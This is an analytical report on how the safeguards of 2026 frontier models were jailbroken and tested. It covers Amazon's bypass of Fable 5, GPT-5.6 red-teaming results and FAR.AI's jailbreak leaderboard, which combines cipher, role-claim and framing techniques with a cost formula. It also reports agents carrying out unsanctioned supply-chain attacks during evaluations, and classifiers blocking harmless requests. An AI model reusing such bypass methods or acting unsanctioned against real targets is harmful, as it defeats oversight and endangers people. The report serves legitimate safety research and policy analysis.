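Moussouris does not consider this a bypass. She argues that finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing code. She helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Her reading is the best independent evidence available, although Anthropic chose who to show the report to.

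Amazon's finding is compatible with the pre-launch results. Anthropic had given most testers offensive tasks and counted a success when the model completed one. Getting Fable 5 to repair some code and check the repair would not have counted as a success by that measure.

### The order of 12 June

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. The government learned of it almost by accident on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

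Jassy was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns that week, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but does not name them or say what they had found.

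The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and allowed the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In several calls with officials that day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak (Fortune, 2026).

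Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent his letter at 5:21 p.m., telling Anthropic that it needed government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. American export law treats giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology as an export, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

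Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government has explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told them the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never meant for AI systems that the public uses over the internet.

Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. This does not contradict the reports that Jassy raised the subject himself, though it may give the impression that the government approached Amazon.

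### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence depends on what it calls a safety margin. It sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, so that dangerous requests fall well past the point where blocking starts. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

To illustrate with invented numbers, a service without a margin might block any request that its classifier rates at least 50 per cent likely to be harmful. Anthropic adds a margin, which in this example would mean blocking requests rated 5 per cent or higher.

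In the first request, a volunteer who maintains a calendar program asks for a fix for a crash caused by very long titles, and a test to confirm that the fix works. The classifier scores this at 10 per cent, because a few people who make such requests have bad intentions. That score is inside the margin, so Fable 5 does not answer the request even though it is almost certainly innocent. The second request is for a program that links several flaws together to take control of strangers' computers. It scores 95 per cent, far beyond the margin.

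Suppose somebody finds a wording that lowers every score by eight points. The calendar request drops to 2 per cent and gets through, while the request for the attack program drops to 87 per cent and is still blocked. In Anthropic's terms, this is a minor jailbreak, because the attacker has got past the classifier but gained only something that was probably harmless. To get the attack program, the attacker would need a wording that lowers its score by more than 90 points. Without the margin, a drop of just over 45 points would be enough.

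The burden falls on people like the calendar volunteer. Real disguises are also less orderly than the example suggests, since one may do little for one request and hide another completely. A universal jailbreak completely hides a whole class of dangerous requests, so a wide margin protects much less against it.

Anthropic says that Amazon's technique was a borderline case that unlocked a behaviour "within the margin", meaning one that it blocks only out of caution. But Anthropic's explanation of its classifiers puts searching for security flaws in an ambiguous category between the margin and plainly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit, which by that explanation went beyond the margin into the ambiguous category. Anthropic's position is still consistent, because it allows that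 a minor jailbreak may sometimes reach this far, but "within the margin" was Anthropic's judgement of its own product.

### The administration's case and Anthropic's reply

The fullest public statement of the administration's case came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports the account he posted the day after the order. Sacks said a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

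Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Other officials complained about Anthropic's attitude. One source told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

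Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. The company wrote that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also tested how much the jailbreak had exposed, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. All the models tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

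These tests rebut the claim that Amazon had reached abilities only Mythos has, but they don't show what the technique could have done on harder targets. A flaw that Haiku can exploit is too easy to distinguish a weak model from a strong one. In Anthropic's tests on a harder target, the Firefox browser's code, Mythos 5 wrote a fully working exploit in 88.4 per cent of trials, compared with 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. Using Amazon's technique on targets like this with Fable 5's safeguards switched on would have been more informative. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published such an experiment, and the administration has published no evidence.

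Whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem depends partly on how long it had. Even its quick retraining of earlier classifiers took longer than 90 minutes, including evaluation and deployment, so withdrawal was the only way to comply in that time. If the official's version is right and the talks began early that morning, a careful repair the same day would still have been difficult. But besides asking for more time, Anthropic told officials that the report revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, so Sacks was broadly right that it declined to act. The dispute is over whether the finding justified any action.

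Most of the outside experts who spoke up did not think Fable 5 posed a unique threat. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of them asked the administration to "Free Fable". They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that Fable 5 refused so readily that security workers joked about it on launch day. Moussouris signed it too, but by her account her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about how the model compares with its rivals than about the jailbreak.

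An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. UK AISI's results partly support this. Mythos 5 completed the institute's simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10, and the institute judged Mythos 5 better at such attacks than any public model it had tested. These results would justify holding Fable 5 to a higher standard than GPT-5.5, but they don't show that Amazon's technique failed to meet a reasonable one.

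Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks based his case on Amazon's finding. UK AISI's unfinished jailbreak, which Anthropic had disclosed on launch day, was a better argument for caution. The institute had already partly completed some agent tasks and expected that it might get further. By 30 June, three weeks after the launch, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. They suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked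 group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon in a separate dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied that earlier quarrels had anything to do with the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who supports some controls on AI exports, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic made its motives questionable.

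### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had ended without a result by Tuesday 16 June. According to press reports, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts told reporters that no developer knows how to build them, and Anthropic had written the same at launch.

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a group of American organisations that the government had approved. The letter allowing this did not change the restrictions on Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks".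 In export control, diversion means that a product reaches people who are not supposed to have it, so the term covers more than jailbreaks.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had worked with the government to train an improved classifier that targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Anthropic gives results only for the technique as Amazon reported it, not for the variations a good retest would include.

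When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws. A user who repeated Amazon's experiment might therefore still get much of the answer. The fix does little to prevent the result Amazon reported, but it is more useful against someone who tries the same approach on difficult code, where Fable 5's greater skill would matter.

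Unlike OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5, this one got an outside check. Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only public source for this verdict, and it does not say how long the researchers worked, what attacks they used, or whether they tried Amazon's technique and variations of it against the new classifier. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order and thought well of safeguards that the order had treated as broken. Both positions could still be right, since strong safeguards can have a hole in them.

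The repair also made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it did not publish the size of the increase. Moussouris had predicted in June that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. After the model returned, she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and argued that making a model worse at finding flaws does not remove them. Without the false-positive rate, readers can't tell how much usefulness defenders lost so that Anthropic could block a technique whose known results weaker models could match.

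Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

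## GPT-5.6 and government testing before release

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies on 26 June 2026, four days before the US government lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5. The Trump administration had asked OpenAI to begin with a limited release. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July, after further testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. No law required the delay, and the White House denied having given permission for the general release.

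GPT-5.6 consists of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI treats all three as High risk in both biology and hacking, one level below Critical, the top of its scale.

### A request that was hard to refuse

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to begin the release with partners the government approved. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved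 it.

The source said the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and officials wanted to know that the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's own results partly support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol was competitive with Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while writing about a third as much output. But Sol never built a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, though it found flaws and pieces of an attack.

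Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI describes the arrangement more mildly, saying that it "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which could equally mean that it notified the government or that the government had a veto.

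OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a broad release, but wrote that it should not become the "long-term default". It argued that the arrangement kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It wanted the repeatable process that the administration had promised but not yet written. Altman told staff he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the preview, and OpenAI released the model generally after 13 days.

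Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, a White House official went further, replying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

That seems right as a statement of law. But the Commerce Department had forced Fable 5 off the market two weeks before the preview, so OpenAI had a recent example of what could happen to a company that disagreed with officials about a model's safety. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. However, OpenAI had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of OpenAI's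 cooperation. An informal request of this kind has no published criteria, so neither OpenAI nor anyone else could know in advance what result would end the wait.

The public also knows very little about the tests. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. Its July system card has a section on attacks by UK AISI but none on attacks by CAISI. CAISI may have attacked the safeguards, measured the model's hacking ability, or both.

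### What the attackers found

OpenAI kept the two-stage monitors it had used since ChatGPT Agent and added another layer for Sol and Terra. While the model writes, small classifiers read its activations, the internal numbers that Anthropic's probes also use. If the pattern looks dangerous, the service pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. On deliberately difficult examples, the full monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of the biological material it was meant to catch, but only 80.6 per cent of the hacking material.

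To look for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks, counted in hours of an Nvidia A100 chip. A single chip would need about 80 years. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps:

| Test on CyberGym | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
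| Jailbreak, blocking on, early safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, so stopping the attack depended on the monitors. The early safeguards were less effective than the 10 per cent completion rate suggests. The attacker completed about 12 per cent of the tasks it could have done without any blocking (10.0 ÷ 83.0). If each task took 100 steps and the blocks were independent, the chance *q* of getting past the safeguards at each step would satisfy *q*¹⁰⁰ = 0.12, so *q* would be about 98 per cent. The repairs stopped this attack completely, but they may not stop others.

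Human testers from four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name, had access from 3 June and tested the safeguards for more than a month. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to draw out forbidden material on several examples, and OpenAI then tried it on longer hacking tasks. The testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI calls this level of access unprecedented and reports that it dealt with all the testers' findings before launch.

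UK AISI had similar access, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, but reported much worse results. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. The jailbreaks did not appear to make the model less capable.

OpenAI published these results in its system card on the day of the general release. They are more informative than the GPT-5.5 results because this time the testers could attack the repaired system, and they broke it again each time they did. OpenAI says it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks, a more cautious claim than it makes about the private firms' findings. It adds that UK AISI expects more testing to reveal similar jailbreaks.

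An outsider without this access would need longer. But OpenAI's automated attackers presumably had at least as much information as the institute. After 700,000 GPU hours of searching and repairing, a human team could still find jailbreaks in an afternoon or two, so computing power evidently did not replace people who try different things.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (June 2026) gives the automated results, including the drop to zero, but no findings from the private firms or UK AISI. Some of those findings may date from after 26 June.

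At the start of the July card, OpenAI adds a point missing from the June one: Sol's hacking safeguards would block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users whose harmless requests were blocked could retry them on a weaker model. OpenAI describes this as a conservative approach while it strengthens the system against attackers who adapt. It looks as if the company tightened the safeguards during the preview, perhaps because UK AISI kept getting through. If so, the 13 days made a difference to the product, though OpenAI published no false-positive rate to show how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

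SecureBio tested Sol with its own set of harmless, borderline and high-risk biology prompts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol answered 99 per cent of the harmless prompts and refused 66 per cent of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. OpenAI's own test of Sol's trained refusals gave a safe response to 94.3 per cent of the most dangerous biology prompts. The two scores are compatible, at least in part, because OpenAI counts any reply without forbidden content as safe, whereas SecureBio looks for a refusal, so a vague but harmless answer would pass only OpenAI's test. The organisations may also define dangerous biology differently.

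OpenAI said that automated attacks would run continuously after the release and that outside testing would also continue. The next results it added to the card, on 3 August, were about a different problem, the hijacking of agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05 per cent of attacks typed directly to Sol succeeded. When attackers hid instructions in material an agent would read, the more capable model was again not the more resistant one, as 3.77 per cent of attacks succeeded against Sol and 2.94 per cent against Luna, the weakest of the three models.

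### Who asks for outside tests, and of what

President Trump signed the order behind the promised process on 2 June, before the Fable 5 dispute and the GPT-5.6 preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified way of measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

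OpenAI's month of previews followed by a launch to selected partners closely resembles this scheme, although the agencies had not finished designing it. But under the order, a model qualifies only by its capabilities, however well its developer protects it, and the order does not mention jailbreaks or testing safeguards. Officials who want to know whether a model's safeguards are adequate, as they reportedly did with GPT-5.6, have to ask separately.

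The agreements between companies and the institutes leave more room for testing safeguards. When NIST announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it emphasised capabilities, as does the centre's current list of tasks. That list includes evaluations of security weaknesses only for adversaries' systems. But the centre attacked Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, so its work under an agreement can go beyond the list.

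Microsoft describes its agreements more broadly. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft includes assessing safeguards in its work with both institutes, and in *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, AISI promises better methods for testing how well safeguards work. Developing methods doesn't necessarily involve attacking a product before its launch, and neither announcement includes a commitment to publish results. Google DeepMind signed a research memorandum with AISI in December 2025.

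Anthropic made the most explicit promise about safeguards on 30 June, as part of the settlement over Fable 5. It said it would give designated parts of the US government early access to its models and their safeguards, so that officials could attack the safeguards before a broad release. It also said it would submit any new safeguard it built in response to a serious jailbreak for independent testing. That amounts to a standing offer of a retest, which GPT-5.5 never publicly had. Anthropic also promised staff and computing power for the work.

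The offer applies only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and Anthropic did not say who would decide which models qualify. It also covers only the American government, so Anthropic broke none of these commitments when it withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute before the model's September release. Lutnick's letter to the company reportedly says that Anthropic also agreed to collaborate on future releases and report malicious activity, which would give the American government a further claim on the company that the British government lacks.

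Audits have a wider reach but may be less demanding about safeguards. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The auditors will start before it is settled what they should check, because the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month after that deadline.

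Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first American state to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An audit usually checks whether a company has followed its own rules. If a company makes a homework helper that must not give answers, an auditor might confirm that the company tests each new version and records the results. A red-teamer would try to make the helper give an answer. The company could pass the audit even if any determined pupil could get answers from the helper, unless the auditor also hires someone to attack it.

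The European Union comes closest to expecting outside attacks on safeguards. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, but they may do it themselves. The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Signatories are also expected to assess whether somebody could get around their safeguards. The code does not give a government institute the right to do the testing, so a developer can satisfy it by hiring a firm of its choice.

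### Models released since July

UK AISI has itself published little about the safeguards on later models. Judging by the titles, no post on its blog up to 26 October reports an attack on the deployed safeguards of a model released after July. This is weak evidence that such testing stopped, because the institute's findings on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 appeared in the developers' system cards and not on its blog. Developers therefore largely control when such findings become public.

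The institute did publish a test of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. In simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This test measured what the model does on its own initiative, whereas a safeguard test measures what a malicious user can get it to do. Unsanctioned attacks could occur even on an account with no history, and a jailbreak classifier might not be designed to detect them.

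The institute's own testing also went wrong. During a routine evaluation of hacking ability, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October the institute published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, and described the changes it had made to its testing environment and the work still to do. Developers hand over unreleased models with their safeguards reduced because they trust the institute to contain them. Testing is voluntary, and an incident like this gives reluctant companies a reason to refuse.

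## FAR.AI's leaderboard: testing without the developers' help

A developer can refuse to give a government institute early access to a model, but it can't easily stop someone from buying access after release and attacking the model. FAR.AI, the Californian non-profit that tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI in 2025, did this in the summer of 2026 with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. It sent the same attacks to all of them through the paid interfaces that any software company can use, and published a ranking on 29 July.

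### How the test worked

FAR.AI started from 67 jailbreaking techniques, most of them from published papers, code repositories and online forums (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Its staff reworked them because developers tend to patch the exact wording of a popular jailbreak but may leave the underlying trick working. Of the 67, 23 carry the forbidden request, 21 make the model more inclined to comply, 17 disguise the text and 6 are follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply.

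A pupil could use one of each to get answers out of the homework helper. She might ask it to fill in the missing pages of an invented answer book, claim to be the head teacher, write the request in a simple cipher, and then ask for more detail. In Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said most of the techniques fail alone and work only when combined. He said many of the best ones resemble social engineering, which means tricking a person into helping.

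The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations. FAR.AI tested 1,500 of them. A computer picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Each was a fixed script that did not change in response to the model's answers.

The testers tried the scripts on 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, without stating a purpose, while the other half make the harmful purpose obvious. FAR.AI wrote or selected all the requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and outside specialists reviewed the technical half.

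To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. It tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, and those that succeeded on at least half were tried on all 72. FAR.AI called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in one domain. This definition is looser than that of Anthropic's bounties, which require an answer to every question, but it covers many more questions.

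Automated graders counted an answer as a success only if it complied, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist for that request. FAR.AI's red-teamers checked the graders by labelling 600 answers themselves. The graders wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes and missed 23.6 per cent of the successes. The published jailbreak counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

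### Two models held and two broke

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert's combinations (of 500) | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

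More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any model. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the previous models from the two companies that did well.

None of the combinations was universal in biology for any of the four models. This could be partly because the graders missed 20 of the 60 real successes in biology that the red-teamers had identified. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67 per cent and fail the 75 per cent test. But ten combinations passed that test against the older Grok 4.3, so the graders can't have made passing impossible.

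The biological safeguards also look stronger by another measure. When FAR.AI sent the requests without any jailbreak, Google's and SpaceXAI's systems blocked between 81 and 100 per cent of the biological ones before the model could answer. They blocked none of the hacking requests at that stage and left the model to refuse them. Gleave says this is because all developers began with biology and some never moved on to the other domains, though he also thinks the line between dangerous and ordinary questions is clearer in biology. Anthropic's system blocked every request in all five domains, which fits the wide safety margin the company had adopted for Fable 5.

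### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also give a fuller estimate for an attacker who needs only one. This attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on about 100 requests, stopping at the first that clears 75 per cent. The expected cost is

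cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*N* / *W*) × *R*,

where *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of combinations that pass the first screen, *N* is the number of combinations and *W* is the number expected to pass both stages. *R* is 1 if the successful jailbreaks are all different and larger if many are near-duplicates.

The two methods rank the companies in the same order but give different weakest domains for Grok. In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI wrote that $24 was enough to break Grok in cyber, its cheapest domain. By the fuller method, cyber was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206, and chemistry was the cheapest, at $102. A large number of similar cyber jailbreaks could explain the difference, because simple division counts each as a separate find. The launch post also overstates what the $58 bought. It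 describes an attack that worked "across every domain", but the paper requires success in only one, and Grok 4.5 did not break in biology.

The $14,000 figure is the least solid. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make *W* zero and the expected cost infinite. It instead set *W* to about 3, because if none of *N* random tries succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 3 in *N* (at the 95 per cent confidence level). This gives a minimum expected cost of $14,200.

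However, Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 whether an attacker screens combinations first or runs every one on the full set. Screening cut Grok's typical cost from $925 to $164, and by the formula it should save even more when nearly every combination fails. If the $14,200 is the cost without screening, the minimum with screening would be about $1,100 (14,200 × 8 ÷ 103), and the gap between Grok and the strongest models would be five- to elevenfold instead of the hundredfold that FAR.AI advertises. The researchers do not explain why the two figures match. The jailbreak counts don't depend on these cost estimates, and 448 against none is a very large difference.

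The estimates are useful for comparing models, but they all leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's tools, so a beginner couldn't expect to break Grok's safeguards for $58.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the ranking together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no jailbreak that is already known, or easy to find by combining known techniques, can reliably get detailed help with the weapons or cyberattacks that FAR.AI tested. A model that fails lacks protection that its competitors already use. Passing does not show that a model is secure, because it may have weaknesses FAR.AI did not look for.

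FAR.AI argues that developers that fail have no technical excuse, because the methods are public. It recommends monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, and testing combinations of attacks. It also suggests governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are good evidence that these defences exist and work against known attacks. They are weaker evidence that the defences rarely block harmless requests, because FAR.AI did not count those blocks, and a model that refused everything would pass. Gleave complained that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and passed it to a weaker model. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a ranking that scores models both on refusing harmful requests under attack and on answering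 harmless ones. That combination would be a fairer basis for a purchasing rule.

### What the ranking leaves out

FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, including the automated method that UK AISI published in February 2026, because it considered them too expensive to run on so many requests. Adaptive attackers are the main threat to the strongest models, so the zeros in the table are weak evidence of how those models would do against a skilled team. UK AISI, which had privileged access, broke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, and Gleave said that FAR.AI needs weeks to find a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models.

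The test also consisted of short conversations, without tools or long tasks, although serious help with a cyberattack usually requires both. FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct. Gleave cited a study in which jailbroken models lost up to 92 per cent of their accuracy on mathematics, and newer research from Anthropic that found almost no loss in recent models.

The launch post argues that security depends on the weakest model an attacker can reach, since someone Claude refuses can try Grok. By that reasoning, the ranking omits the most important models, which are the ones anyone can download. Gleave said FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break one, and FAR.AI itself used a jailbroken DeepSeek model to write dangerous questions. Stronger safeguards on Grok and Gemini would still help to the extent that those models are more capable than the downloadable ones.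 FAR.AI plans to add a section for downloadable models once it works out a fair standard for them.

### Testing without permission

FAR.AI did not need the companies' consent, so none of them could choose the questions, limit the attacks or withhold the result. It also gave all four models the same test, whereas developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model.

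The disadvantage of testing without the developers' help is legal uncertainty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that trying to draw out harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies. Security researchers often rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith, but many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes that offer it, so testers may not be protected. A developer could ban the tester and might in principle sue for breach of contract.

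FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, many of them asking for help with weapons of mass destruction. Timm and colleagues do not say whether any company suspended FAR.AI's accounts. That would have been worth reporting, because the cost estimates do not include replacing banned accounts, though Gleave pointed out that people can buy new ones from resellers.

A company that wanted to stop the next test could try to shut FAR.AI out, but it would look like it was hiding something. An unknown researcher doing the same work would have much less protection and might reasonably decide not to report a jailbreak.

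### The companies' replies and FAR.AI's clients

FAR.AI sent the companies a full version of the report before publication so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. Anthropic said the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, said the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment.

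Shah is right that 249 jailbreaks could all be minor, and FAR.AI did not measure how much each would help an attacker. But *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a severity scale that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Google DeepMind, proposed in November. It grades jailbreaks on the capability an attacker gains, their scope and how easy they are to use. The Gemini jailbreaks would probably score high on scope and ease of use, since each is a fixed script that works on most requests in a domain.

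FAR.AI is not entirely independent of the companies it ranks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave state that it tests unreleased models for many leading developers, which they do not name. Like any hired firm, it therefore has a reason to be gentle with its clients. Even without favouritism, the work could help a client's ranking, because a developer that has already received FAR.AI's attacks could have trained its safeguards on similar ones. Outsiders can't rule this out by repeating the test, since FAR.AI gives the full version only to governments, developers and established researchers who ask for it.

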